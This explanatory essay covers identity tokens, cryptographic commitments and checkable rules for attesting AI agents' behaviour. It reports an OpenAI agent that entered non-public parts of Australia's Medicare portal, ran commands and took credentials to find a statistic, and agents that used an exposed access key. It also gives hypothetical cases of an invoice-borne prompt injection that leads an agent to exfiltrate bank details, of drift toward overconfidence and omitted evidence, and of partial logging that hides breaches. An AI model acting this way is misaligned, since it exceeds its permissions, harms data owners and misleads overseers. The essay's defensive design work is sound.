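# Continuous behavioural attestation for AI agents

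## What an agent's identity token tells a server

Continuous behavioural attestation is a proposed way for an AI agent to give the services it uses evidence about its own conduct. An agent here is an AI model together with the prompts, memory, tools and software through which it acts. It might book travel, sort invoices or look up government statistics for someone. In security engineering, attestation means signed evidence about a system, produced for someone who cannot inspect it directly. Under the proposal, an agent would commit to a rule about its actions, and the services it calls could later verify cryptographically that it had kept to the rule, though nobody has a general way of doing this yet.

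Methods for showing who an agent is and what it may do are much further along. An agent usually does this with an identity token, a signed and typically short-lived message that it sends with each request. The service that receives the request (the server) checks the token and then answers or refuses. The person or organisation that runs the agent is its operator.

Suppose an accountant lets an agent read invoices from her firm's bookkeeping service to prepare a tax return. One of the first forty invoices it reads contains white text on a white background, instructing any AI that reads it to collect every customer's bank details and send them to an outside address. This attack is called prompt injection, and it sometimes works. Here it does, and the agent asks the bookkeeping server for the rest of the invoices. The agent's token is genuine, in date and covers reading invoices, so the server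 provides them. The agent then sends out the bank details without going through the bookkeeping server, which has no record of it.

An agent's behaviour can change without an attacker. If Maria's firm had swapped in a different model overnight, or if the agent's memory had filled up with material that changed how it acts, the token would look the same.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's health insurance programme. According to OpenAI's later statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was experimental, for internal use only, and ran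 without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the figure, it found a route to non-public parts of the service, ran commands there, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached anyone's medical records.

The agent used no login. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails tabled in parliament, quotes OpenAI's notice to the agency. According to the notice, the model had found that the server would run commands sent through the public page for requesting reports, with no need for "a private account or password".

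Some researchers doubted that there had been a break-in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site's code and found that the portal sent people who wanted statistics to a guest address that needed no credentials. On that evidence, the agent might simply have followed the site's directions. Three days later, OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The agent also ran commands and created a test file on the server, which is hard to explain as ordinary browsing. Both accounts are probably right, and the agent entered through the guest address and then did much more than a visitor should.

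The portal's staff had an anonymous guest session and the text of its requests to go on that night. The text alone might have been enough to alert them, since a request that makes a reporting tool execute commands ought to stand out to anyone monitoring for it. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, report that the prime minister wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed the breach.

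An identity token would have added a contact name. That would have been useful because Services Australia, the agency responsible, first heard of the matter from an email that OpenAI sent to a public tip-off address on 10 September, which staff picked up the following afternoon. But a token would not have stopped the agent, and it could only have contained what OpenAI knew at the time, which was very little. The company's security team documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Even after that review, OpenAI's September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things retrieved.

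Before the agent turned to Medicare, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. That history would have been good reason for the portal to refuse the agent's next request, but standard identity tokens have no field for it.

OpenAI's review also found an incident more like Maria's. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system for its configuration and aggregate survey statistics. It is unclear whether the department meant that data to be open. The key worked for the agents, as such keys do for anyone who has a copy.

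### Hashes, keys and signatures

To improve on a bare access key, a server needs a way to check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it since.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The commonest one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. For the word "hello" they begin 2cf24dba; for "Hello", with a capital, they begin 185f8db3, and the rest differs just as thoroughly. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash therefore serves as a fingerprint. If Maria has the hash of a file, she can tell later whether someone has handed her that file or a doctored copy. (Cryptographic commitments, which the whole proposal depends on, start from this property.)

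A key pair is two mathematically related numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares with everyone. The owner uses the private key to sign messages. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to produce one.

A small example shows how this works in RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message has the hash 4. To sign, the owner raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the server raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the message, its hash would be different, say 5, and the check would fail. Anyone can work out the private key in this example, because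 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real keys commonly use a 617-digit number, which no published method can factor in a practical amount of time.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the claims they encode are true. How reliable those claims are depends on who signed them and how much the signer knew.

### Reading the token field by field

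Maria's agent gets its token from the firm's login service, which records a few facts in it and signs it. The usual format, the JSON Web Token, is a list of named fields followed by a signature. Anyone who holds the token can normally read it, because the signature protects the fields against changes but does not hide them.

| Field | In Maria's token | Use to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The firm's login service | Whose public key to test the signature with |
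| Subject | Maria | The user who delegated her authority |
| Actor | Invoice agent no. 7 | The agent that is making the request |
| Audience | The bookkeeping service | Which server the token is for |
| Scope | Read invoices | What the agent may do |
| Issue and expiry | 9.00 and 10.00 | When the token is valid |
| Confirmation | Hash of the agent's public key | Which key the sender must hold |

When a human delegates to an agent, the subject of the agent's token is the human, and a separate field identifies the agent.

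The bookkeeping server first checks that the login service that issued the token is on its list of trusted issuers. If it is, the server hashes the token's contents and checks the signature with the login service's public key. If the signature is invalid, the server rejects the token, because anyone could have written the other fields. Otherwise, it compares the audience with its own name, the expiry with its clock, and the scope with the requested action. A request to delete an invoice would fail the scope check.

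The confirmation field protects against token theft. Without it, the token is a bearer token, meaning anyone who has it can use it, so a thief who copies one out of a log file can use it until it expires. To bind the token to one agent, the issuer puts a hash of the agent's public key in the confirmation field. With each request, the agent sends its public key and a short, newly signed message giving the time and the address it is calling. The server hashes the key, compares the result with the confirmation field, and checks the signature. A thief who has the token but not the private key cannot use it.

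This kind of binding would have made the exposed key in Victoria useless to a stranger. It doesn't help Maria, because her agent still holds its own private key at 9.20 and the software signs each request just as it did at 9.00.

### Stretching tokens over agents

Tokens like these are older than AI agents. People have long used them, under a standard called OAuth 2.0, to let one service read their data on another, as when an online calendar reads their airline bookings. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds a token that describes the logged-in user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending these standards so that a server can verify that its caller is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this human granted the permissions in use.

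In this design, Maria logs in with an identity provider and gets the ordinary user token. She registers her agent with the same provider, which gives it an agent-ID token containing a unique identifier and, if she likes, documentation of what the agent can and cannot do. Maria then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for instance by their hashes, so that nobody can transfer her permission to another agent. The delegation token also contains the scope of her permission and an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and it can include a summary of the agent's goal.

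An agent's token can also list its limitations. South and colleagues describe a text-only agent that logs into a telemedicine portal with a doctor's plain credentials. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment that it cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, with a stock caveat that the doctor overlooks. A token listing "text only" would have let the portal flag the case for human review. Tokens can therefore contain more than names and permissions, but only facts that somebody knows in advance.

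The paper warns against relying on plain English to define an agent's scope, because terms like "sensitive data" change meaning with context and a model that interprets its own permissions is open to prompt injection. It proposes that a language model translate the user's wishes into a formal policy, which the user then corrects and approves. For example, a user might want an agent to read and write the folders of one project but stay out of the financial ones. The model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, and ordinary software enforces the list.

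Limiting which resources an agent can reach is the best defence identity systems have against a hijacked agent, because the limit holds even when the model has been fooled. If Maria had restricted her agent to last quarter's invoices, the thief would have got only those. But an agent needs some access to be useful, and the damage in her case fell within that access. South and colleagues concede that formal policies suit lists of resources better than open-ended tasks. A policy can list the folders Maria's agent may read, but it is poorly suited to ensuring that the agent uses what it reads only for the tax return, which was the restriction that mattered in her case.

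The scheme also has drawbacks. Users have to sign in separately for each service, and the identity provider can track every service an agent visits. An agent could skip the full sign-in and present its delegation token directly, but the server would then have weaker assurance that the token is still current.

Later that year, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation with many contributors, reviewed the whole field. According to the paper, existing standards work well when one organisation controls both the agent and the tools it uses. They start to fail when agents cross between organisations, work for hours without their users or hand tasks to other agents.

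A good part of the paper is about impersonation. Many agents use their user's login, so the log shows Maria doing things that her agent did. The remedy is a token that names both the user and the agent, as in the table above. This helps mainly afterwards, when someone has to work out which agent did what and on whose authority.

Permissions are harder to manage when one agent delegates to another. If Maria's agent passes the bank reconciliation to a specialist agent, the specialist should have fewer permissions than the first agent, and the server at the end should be able to trace the chain back to Maria. One solution is for each agent to request a narrower token from a central server, which keeps control in one place but takes time. Token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits let the holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. However, if Maria withdraws her permission, there is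 no clear way to revoke every narrowed copy that agents have already passed on. South suggests limiting the number of operations a token allows as well as how long it lasts. An agent that manages an advertising budget can make hundreds of calls in a few seconds, so a one-hour expiry time hardly restrains it.

For sites on the open web, such as the Medicare portal, the paper points to Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes most internet standards. An agent's platform would sign its web requests, so that a site could tell a known operator's agent from anonymous traffic. The site could then let identified agents in, restrict the rest, and know which company to complain to if something went wrong.

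### Where the standards stand

As of April 2026, no single standard covered an agent's identity from registration to removal. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, graded the main candidates and found that authentication, or proving who is calling, was the most mature part. SPIFFE already issues short-lived credentials to running programs on a large scale, after checking the requesting program's properties. OAuth 2.0 earned only a partial mark because it handles one step of delegation but has no good way to handle chains.

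The IETF working group on credentials for programs also had a draft architecture for agent identity, called AIMS, to consider. The draft was an individual submission, assembled largely from existing standards, and its security sections were not yet written. The cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper with five areas of focus and no guidance on implementation. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative had begun in February.

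Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys. When agents share a key, a server cannot tell one from another, let alone judge how any of them behaves.

One later proposal does begin to address conduct. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* that agents are too unpredictable for fixed scopes. In their June draft, an agent asking for access would propose constraints on its own behaviour, written in Rego, a language for policies that software can evaluate. The document is at an early stage. Anyone may submit an internet-draft, and this one expires on 11 December 2026 unless someone renews it. It is still interesting because it makes the constraint part of the permission. A constraint could, for example,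 cap the number of invoices Maria's agent reads in an hour. But the server has access only to its own traffic, so it could not enforce a ban on posting the invoices elsewhere.

### What the token leaves out

Every field in Maria's token dates from nine o'clock. The login service could issue a new token every five minutes, which would limit how long a thief or a dismissed agent could keep using one. But it would still check only Maria's account, the agent's registration and the list of permissions before issuing the 9.20 token. Unless the login service also watched the agent at work, the new token would differ from the old one only in its time.

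Identity specialists have begun to describe the problem in similar terms. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* locates the failure of delegated authority at the moment of action, when the permission may no longer fit the circumstances. Otsuka and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the models, which can give different outputs for identical inputs. Verifying what an agent is therefore does not establish what it will do. Even a token that carried hashes of the agent's model and tools would identify those components but not predict the agent's next action. The OpenID paper's list of unsolved problems includes automatically checking that an agent's actions stay within its goals and constraints.

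*Behavioral Credentials*, an essay published by the technology publisher O'Reilly in April 2026, gives the fullest statement of the gap, arguing that "current credentials attest too little". In its example, a company reviews a research agent, finds it careful about sources and honest about uncertainty, and gives it credentials. Six weeks later, the agent sends a growing share of its queries to search services outside its original pattern. It also sounds certain about ambiguous questions and tends to leave out evidence that conflicts with its conclusions. The agent drifted as context and memory built up, without any attack or retraining, and its credentials are still valid.

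The case is made up, and the essay doesn't measure how often agents drift like this. The argument holds anyway, because a company that checks only credentials would miss the change whether it was common or rare. The remedy is more debatable. O'Reilly's essay proposes that the company record how the agent behaves when it passes review, compare its live behaviour with that baseline, and reduce its access as the two diverge. This is close to the behavioural trust scores used in other designs. It could work inside one company, but an outside server would have to take the operator's word for both the baseline and the comparison. Comparing behaviour with a baseline also doesn't test whether the agent keeps a rule. An agent can change its habits a good deal without breaking any rule, while Maria's agent needed only one more request for invoices, like the forty before it, to break one.

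## What it would mean to commit to behaviour

Maria's firm could have promised the bookkeeping service that its agent would send invoice data only to the firm's own computers. After a breach, such a promise is useful only if the firm can't quietly change its wording. Cryptographers have a standard tool for this called a commitment, which is a short value that fixes some data so that nobody can change the data later without detection. The word has a broader meaning in everyday use, and much of the confusion about committing to behaviour comes from mixing up the two meanings.

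### Sealing a value

In *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, Rotem (2023) compares a commitment to a locked, opaque box. Alice puts a message in the box, locks it and gives it to Bob. Bob can't see the message until Alice sends him the key, a property cryptographers call hiding. Alice can't change the message once Bob has the box, a property they call binding.

In practice, the box is often a hash. To commit to a message m, Alice picks a long random string r and computes

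c = H(m, r)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. She sends c to Bob and keeps m and r to herself. To open the commitment, she sends him both, and Bob hashes them and compares the result with c.

The random string protects messages that are easy to guess. Suppose a company commits to a limit of 60 requests per minute for its agent by hashing the number alone. Anyone can find the limit by hashing 1, 2, 3 and so on until a hash matches. A later set of lecture notes from Stanford University rejects the plain hash H(m) as a commitment for this reason. If the company hashes the number together with a random 256-bit string r, a snooper would have to guess r as well.

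Hiding is formally defined by a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives a commitment to one of them, picked at random, and guesses which one it is. The scheme is hiding if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. It is binding if no efficient attacker can find two different messages, each with its own random string, that produce the same commitment c.

Rotem proves both properties for the hash scheme, assuming H behaves like a random function. If r and the hash are n bits long and the attacker computes q hashes, the attacker's advantage over a coin toss is at most q / (2ⁿ − q), and the chance of breaking the binding is at most (q² + 1) / 2ⁿ. With 256 bits and 2⁸⁰ hashes (roughly a million billion billion), these bounds are about 1 in 2¹⁷⁶ and 1 in 2⁹⁶. Real hash functions aren't random, so the proof is strong evidence that the scheme is secure in practice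 but doesn't guarantee it.

Two people in different places can use a commitment to toss a coin. Alice picks 0 or 1 and sends Bob a commitment to it. Bob picks 0 or 1 and tells her. Alice then opens her commitment, and the result depends on whether the two numbers match. Bob doesn't know Alice's number when he chooses his, and Alice can't change hers after hearing his.

But Alice learns the result before Bob does. If she has lost, she can refuse to open the box, and nothing in the mathematics prevents this. The commitment fixed a number that already existed when she sealed the box, but it did not constrain what she did next.

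An AI agent's operator can commit to anything that is already a file, such as the text of a rule, a program or a model's weights. It can't commit to the agent's future actions in the same way, because they will depend on emails the agent hasn't received and web pages it hasn't read. If the operator seals the sentence "at most 60 requests a minute", it can later prove that it wrote the sentence, but not that the agent obeyed it. A commitment to behaviour therefore needs a second part that connects the agent's later conduct to the sealed value, and proposals differ mainly in what that part is.

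### A refund agent and its five rules

An online shoe shop has an agent that handles refunds. Customers write in, the agent reads the order and decides, and for each refund it calls a payment server that belongs to a separate payment company. The shop is the operator. The payment company could lose money if the agent misbehaves, and it can't look inside the shop's systems. To reassure it, the shop offers five rules:

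- (a) The agent connects only to hosts (named computers on the network) on an agreed list.
- (b) It makes at most 60 requests in any minute.
- (c) It eventually confirms every refund to the customer.
- (d) It treats like customers alike.
- (e) It is honest.

Like Maria's bookkeeping server, the payment server records only its own traffic, which leaves out the agent's other connections, its messages to customers and the refunds it turned down. If the shop also uses a second payment company, neither company can count all the agent's requests.

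### Software, rules and penalties

The shop could commit to the software by hashing the model's weights, the prompts and the surrounding code, giving the payment company the hash, and later proving that exactly this software had handled the refunds. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) worked out a version of this for economic mechanisms, such as auction rules that turn bids into a winner and a price. The organiser commits to a hidden mechanism and later gives a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the private data, that it ran the mechanism properly. In an ordinary auction, this is enough to show that the outcome was correct, because the rules and the bids determine it. Proving which software ran establishes much less about a language model's behaviour, because the shop's agent could match its hash and still follow a customer's hidden instruction to refund an order twice.

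*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) makes this distinction explicit. PTV is an internet-draft from April 2026 that expired in October. In its basic form, the agent's machine has a tamper-resistant chip that holds a key. The server sends a fresh random number so the agent can't reuse an old answer. The agent returns either signed evidence or a zero-knowledge proof about its configuration, for example that the configuration's hash matches the one recorded at enrolment. In a prototype, a proof took about 187 milliseconds to generate and under 5 to verify.

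PTV protects what Damodaran calls identity binding, which means that the agent is the one that enrolled and a trusted signer holds its key. The draft puts behavioural continuity, which is whether the agent still behaves as it should after its context has changed, out of scope. PTV doesn't detect prompt injection, or drift after an agent has summarised its own context to save space. A valid attestation from an agent that has drifted is therefore a "false signal" of continuity. More surprisingly, the draft also lists replacing the model's weights after enrolment as a change that PTV doesn't detect, which is hard to reconcile with its aim of proving that an agent runs an authorised model. The message format has an optional field for a "behavior fingerprint", but the draft doesn't define its contents.

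Alternatively, the shop could commit to a rule and remain free to change the software, including the model. It would give the payment company rule (b) on Monday, and on Tuesday it would prove that the agent's trace, the ordered record of its inputs, actions and outputs, contains no minute with more than 60 requests. This is behavioural attestation proper, which shows that observed actions satisfied a stated rule. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents such a system for agents on high-performance computing clusters, whose constraints come from the job each agent is authorised to do. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent's action come with a proof that it satisfies an agreed formal policy. The server could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation.

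The rule doesn't have to be public. A shop that approves refunds under 30 euros without review would rather its customers didn't know the limit. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* deals with a harder case, government access to encrypted data under rules that may be secret. It proposes audits that let anyone verify that the records follow the rules without seeing either. The design also prevents back-dating, which should concern the payment company too. A hash only shows that a text hasn't changed since someone else received the hash, so the shop has to hand over the hash before the agent acts.

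*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) describes TrustTrack, a protocol that comes close to this. Each agent has a lasting identifier tied to its keys. Before joining a task, the agent discloses its policy, a signed, machine-readable document that can include request limits, legal restrictions and boundaries on data. A hash of the policy goes onto a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. This fixes the policy's text and date. Li calls this the policy commitment layer. The agent then signs a log entry for each action, with the time, parameters, context and policy hash.

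Under TrustTrack, the shop would put rule (b) in the policy, and anyone with the log could count the entries for each minute. But the agent writes the log, so if it makes 61 requests in a minute and logs only 60, it will still appear to comply. The policy hash in each entry shows which rule the agent claimed to be acting under, but not whether the action complied. Policies can also contain ethical rules, which nobody can check by counting. Li presents the paper as a vision and a blueprint. A signed policy and a signed log fall well short of supporting its claim that agents could prove their compliance in real time without relying on reputation or human oversight.

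Economists use "commitment" differently, to mean an arrangement that makes a promise costly or impossible to break. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) list escrow payments, legal contracts and assurance contracts (as on Kickstarter, where pledges count only if enough people make them) as devices that agents could use. The shop might deposit 10,000 euros and forfeit it if the agent breaks rule (b). Unlike a hash, a deposit influences future conduct, but someone still has to establish that a breach occurred. Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can pay out automatically, don't remove this problem. Chan and colleagues point out that they don't work for facts that lack a reliable digital source, and whether the agent contacted an unlisted host would be such a fact. Hu and Rong (2025) also note in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that a deposit won't deter anyone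 who expects to gain more than its value by cheating.

A workable scheme would probably combine these approaches. The penalty gives the shop a reason to keep the rule, the proof about the trace shows whether the shop kept it, and the evidence about the software helps show whose trace it is.

### Permission, prediction, reputation and enforcement

Permission comes from the party receiving the requests. The payment company might allow the shop 600 requests a minute while the shop commits to 60. A burst of 200 in a minute would then be permitted but would still breach the shop's commitment. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) explores proofs that tie an agent, a specific request and its context to the policy that allows it. Such a proof would be far more precise than the scope field in Maria's token, but it would still only show that the agent had permission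 to make the request.

Test results are predictions. If the shop tries its agent on 1,000 invented complaints and it handles 997 properly, the payment company has a useful forecast, but the forecast can be wrong without anyone having broken a promise. Chan and colleagues warn that a certificate's claims about an agent's future behaviour can become outdated the longer the agent operates, and that it may be difficult to put useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. Certifiers can also be bad at their job. TRUSTe issued privacy certificates to websites, often without making the checks it claimed to make, and there is evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

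A good reputation isn't a commitment either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and notes that an agent can inflate it by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Hu and Rong describe a worse case, in which an agent builds trust by behaving well in small transactions and then cheats in a large one. The history is accurate in both cases, but it doesn't commit the agent to anything in the next transaction. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for agents that deal with strangers, separates client feedback from validation, which can involve re-running the work, a cryptographic proof or trusted hardware. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents that use the standard, feedback is meant for low-stakes tasks and validation for high-stakes ones, which seems right.

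Enforcement, when it works, prevents the breach. If the payment server refuses the 61st request in any minute, the payment company doesn't need a promise about traffic to that server. Hu and Rong describe such constraints as a substitute for trust. But the payment company can't install a firewall in the shop's network. The shop can, and a firewall that blocks unlisted hosts is probably the best way to keep rule (a). The payment company then needs evidence that the firewall was on and that all of the agent's traffic went through it, so it still needs attestation.

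### Six conditions for relying on a commitment

The payment company may trust the shop for all sorts of reasons, such as having done business with it for ten years. For it to rely on the commitment itself, six conditions have to hold:

1. The rule is checkable, meaning that a program can decide from a record whether the agent kept it.
2. The system that acts is the one that committed.
3. The record is complete, so that it leaves out no action the rule covers.
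4. The check is sound and affordable.
5. The evidence is still current when the server relies on it.
6. A breach costs someone who could have prevented it.

To see why each of them is necessary, suppose that the other five hold and this one doesn't.

Without a checkable rule, even a perfect record won't settle a dispute. Suppose the agent tells a customer that her refund should arrive within three days, when the average is four. One reviewer will consider this a breach of rule (e), another will consider it merely optimistic, and the shop can always side with the second. Rule (b) leaves much less to argue about once the parties agree on what counts as a request. But it isn't sufficient, because an agent can follow it while paying out sixty fraudulent refunds a minute. Hu and Rong make this point when they write that proofs guarantee "integrity, not alignment".

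If a different system can act in the agent's place, the evidence may be about the wrong system. The shop might commit on behalf of a well-tested agent and then send half of its refunds through an old script that uses the same key. The agent's own record would be spotless but useless to the payment company. Signatures don't solve this because, as Sokolov (2026) explains in an internet-draft on signed records of agents' actions, they don't establish what software was using the key. PTV's identity binding is meant to fill this gap.

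TrustTrack's log was incomplete because it left out the 61st request. Hu and Rong call this partial logging, where an agent proves only its favourable actions. A single missing entry can hide a violation of a rule that forbids something. The shop could produce a signed record of ten million connections to listed hosts, but this wouldn't prove that the agent followed rule (a), because the agent could have made one other connection and left it out. Hashes and signatures protect existing entries but can't reveal that one was never written. In Maria's case, the missing entry would have been the one for the message with the bank details.

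A check is sound if a false claim almost never passes it. Suppose the payment company examines 14 random minutes out of each day's 1,440. An agent that breaks rule (b) in a single minute will go undetected about 99 times in 100. Counting the requests in every minute would solve this with little computation, but other checks need far more. If a proof takes an hour to generate and customers expect their refunds in seconds, the payment company will approve the refunds first and look at the proofs later, if at all. Hu and Rong add that attackers can exploit computationally heavy checks by flooding a server with them.

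Even a complete and sound proof goes out of date. If the shop proves compliance every midnight and the agent starts sending card details to an unlisted host at 10 a.m., the payment company will keep accepting its requests for another 14 hours, up to 50,400 of them at 60 a minute. NBTP, a draft protocol at the IETF (2026), lets trust decay when fresh attestations stop arriving and treats missing attestations as a security event. Without the second rule, an agent that had just broken a rule could protect its standing by sending nothing. PTV recommends accepting an attestation for at most 300 seconds, although its fresh evidence is about the agent's configuration.

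The payment company could enforce rules about the request itself by refusing any request without a valid proof, and Gabbay's certificates would suit this well. Other rules need a penalty for breaking them. If the agent contacts an unlisted host, the evidence comes afterwards, and until then the company's only protection is that somebody had a reason to prevent it. The penalty has little effect if the shop can discard the agent's key and register a new one in five minutes. It also has to fall on the right party. Fining the company that trained the model would do little about a host list that the shop's own staff maintain. The agent can't be held to the promise either, because the shop controls whether it runs. An agent that has promised to confirm every refund can't do so after the shop has switched it off, so rule (c) has to be the shop's promise.

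## Which behaviour can be written as a checkable rule

The shoe shop offered the payment company five rules for its refund agent, and some are much easier to check than others. A few lines of code could check the host list and the request limit against a complete trace of the agent's day. No trace, however long, could show that the agent had broken the rule to confirm every refund eventually. To write a test for honesty, a programmer would first have to decide what counts as a lie.

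### Breaches that a trace can show

In theoretical computer science, a property is the set of traces that obey a rule. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made precise the distinction between two basic kinds of property, safety and liveness.

A safety property forbids something bad. If a trace breaks it, some finite opening part of the trace contains the breach, and nothing later can undo it. The host list, rule (a), is a safety property. If the agent connects to an unlisted host at 10.14, the trace up to 10.14 is enough to prove the breach. The request limit, rule (b), is also a safety property, once the parties settle what "any minute" means. If it means a clock minute, the agent can send 60 requests at 10.00.59 and another 60 at 10.01.00 without breaking the limit. If it means any 60-second period, the 61st of those requests breaks it.

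A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. Rule (c), the promise to confirm every refund, is a liveness property. Even if a customer has waited three weeks for her confirmation, the trace doesn't prove a breach, because the agent might still send it tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider showed that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Pay all approved refunds and no others" combines a ban on unapproved refunds with a duty to pay approved ones eventually. A finite trace can prove a breach only of the ban.

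Adding a deadline makes the rule checkable. "The agent confirms every refund within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a trace that shows no confirmation more than 24 hours after a refund proves a breach. The shop loses some flexibility, since a confirmation after 25 hours now counts as a failure. The payment company has to wait for its answer, because a proof produced at midnight on Tuesday can give a final result only for refunds made by midnight on Monday. The trace also needs timestamps that the shop can't change.

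Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that only watches a program and halts it before a forbidden step can enforce nothing but safety properties. Such a monitor can stop an agent from connecting to an unlisted host. It can't enforce a rule that the agent must send a confirmation email, with or without a 24-hour deadline, because halting the agent neither sends the email nor stops the clock. To enforce the rule, the monitor would have to send the email itself.

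### Rules that compare customers

Suppose Anna and Ahmed each ask for a 45-euro refund for shoes that fell apart after 40 days, and the agent pays Anna but refuses Ahmed. Each conversation looks reasonable by itself, and only comparing them suggests that the agent broke rule (d), which requires it to treat similar customers the same way.

Some requirements apply to a collection of traces as a whole and can't be checked one trace at a time. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) called these hyperproperties. Confidentiality often has this form. For example, the agent's replies to Anna shouldn't change when Ahmed's bank details change, and a single trace can't show whether they would.

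Two traces are sometimes enough to prove a breach. The shop could rerun the agent on Ahmed's claim with only the name changed. If the agent always gave the same answer to the same input, a different outcome would prove that the name affected the decision. But language models often give different answers to the same input, so one pair of runs proves little, and the shop would have to run both versions many times.

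The shop could also rewrite the rule as a statistic over one long trace. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose comparing one group of customers with the rest using a z-test, which measures how surprising a gap between two rates would be if the true rates were equal. Suppose the agent approves 300 of 400 claims from rural customers (75 per cent) and 1,360 of 1,600 from everyone else (85 per cent). The gap is 4.8 standard errors, which would occur by chance only a few times in a million. Marín and Chaudhary haven't yet measured how well their system works, but the test is standard and a program can easily check that the figure stays below 3. However, this is no longer the same rule. If rural customers send in more late claims, the agent could treat everyone alike and still fail.

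### What Rice's theorem rules out

The payment company would rather know in advance that the agent will never contact an unlisted host. A theorem proved by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 limits when this is possible. It covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has such a property.

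No checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever contact an unlisted host. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes running. Suppose a checker for unlisted contact existed. To find out whether a program P ever finishes, one could write a program Q that runs P with its network access cut off and then contacts an unlisted host. Q makes contact only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

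A recorded trace of an agent's behaviour can be checked, even though the agent is a program that may write and run other programs. Checking a trace with 10,000 connections takes 10,000 look-ups against the host list. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns everything that arbitrary programs might do, and behavioural attestation covers only what one agent did.

The conclusion also fails for many particular programs. No method can prove things about every program, but people can still prove things about one, especially if they wrote it with proof in mind. The shop's firewall is a good candidate for such a proof. If all the agent's traffic goes through the firewall, a proof about the firewall also covers the agent, whatever model the agent runs.

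Trying every input to the model itself is possible in principle, but there are too many inputs to do it in practice. A language model with a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs and does a limited amount of arithmetic to produce each token (a word or part of a word). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

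Rice's theorem applies when a rule about a trace depends on what a program could do. Suppose the shop promises that its agent will never install a script that could leak card details. Even if the trace contains the full text of every script, no general method can decide from that text whether a script could leak card details. The shop would do better to promise that the agent installs only scripts whose hashes are on an approved list.

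### Contracts with hard and soft rules

Programmers have long attached checkable rules to software, a practice Bertrand Meyer named design by contract. The rules are conditions that must hold before a function runs, after it runs, or throughout. Several researchers have adapted the idea to AI agents. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets limits on an agent's resources and time, which are among the easiest things to count. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) covers conduct more broadly.

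Bhardwaj's contracts contain preconditions, rules about the agent's state, rules about its actions, and recovery steps. A hard rule, such as a refund limit, allows no exceptions. A soft rule, such as a polite tone, allows lapses as long as the agent recovers within k steps. Bhardwaj describes soft rules as "bounded liveness", but under Alpern and Schneider's definition the bound makes them safety properties. An agent satisfies the contract if it has a probability of at least p of keeping every hard rule for the whole session, and a probability of at least p of recovering in time from every soft lapse larger than a tolerance δ.

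Recovery makes a large difference in long sessions. An agent that follows its rules with probability 0.99 at each step has a 36.6 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a lapse. If recovery repairs 95 per cent of lapses, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired lapses is at least 95 per cent. Both figures assume that lapses occur independently.

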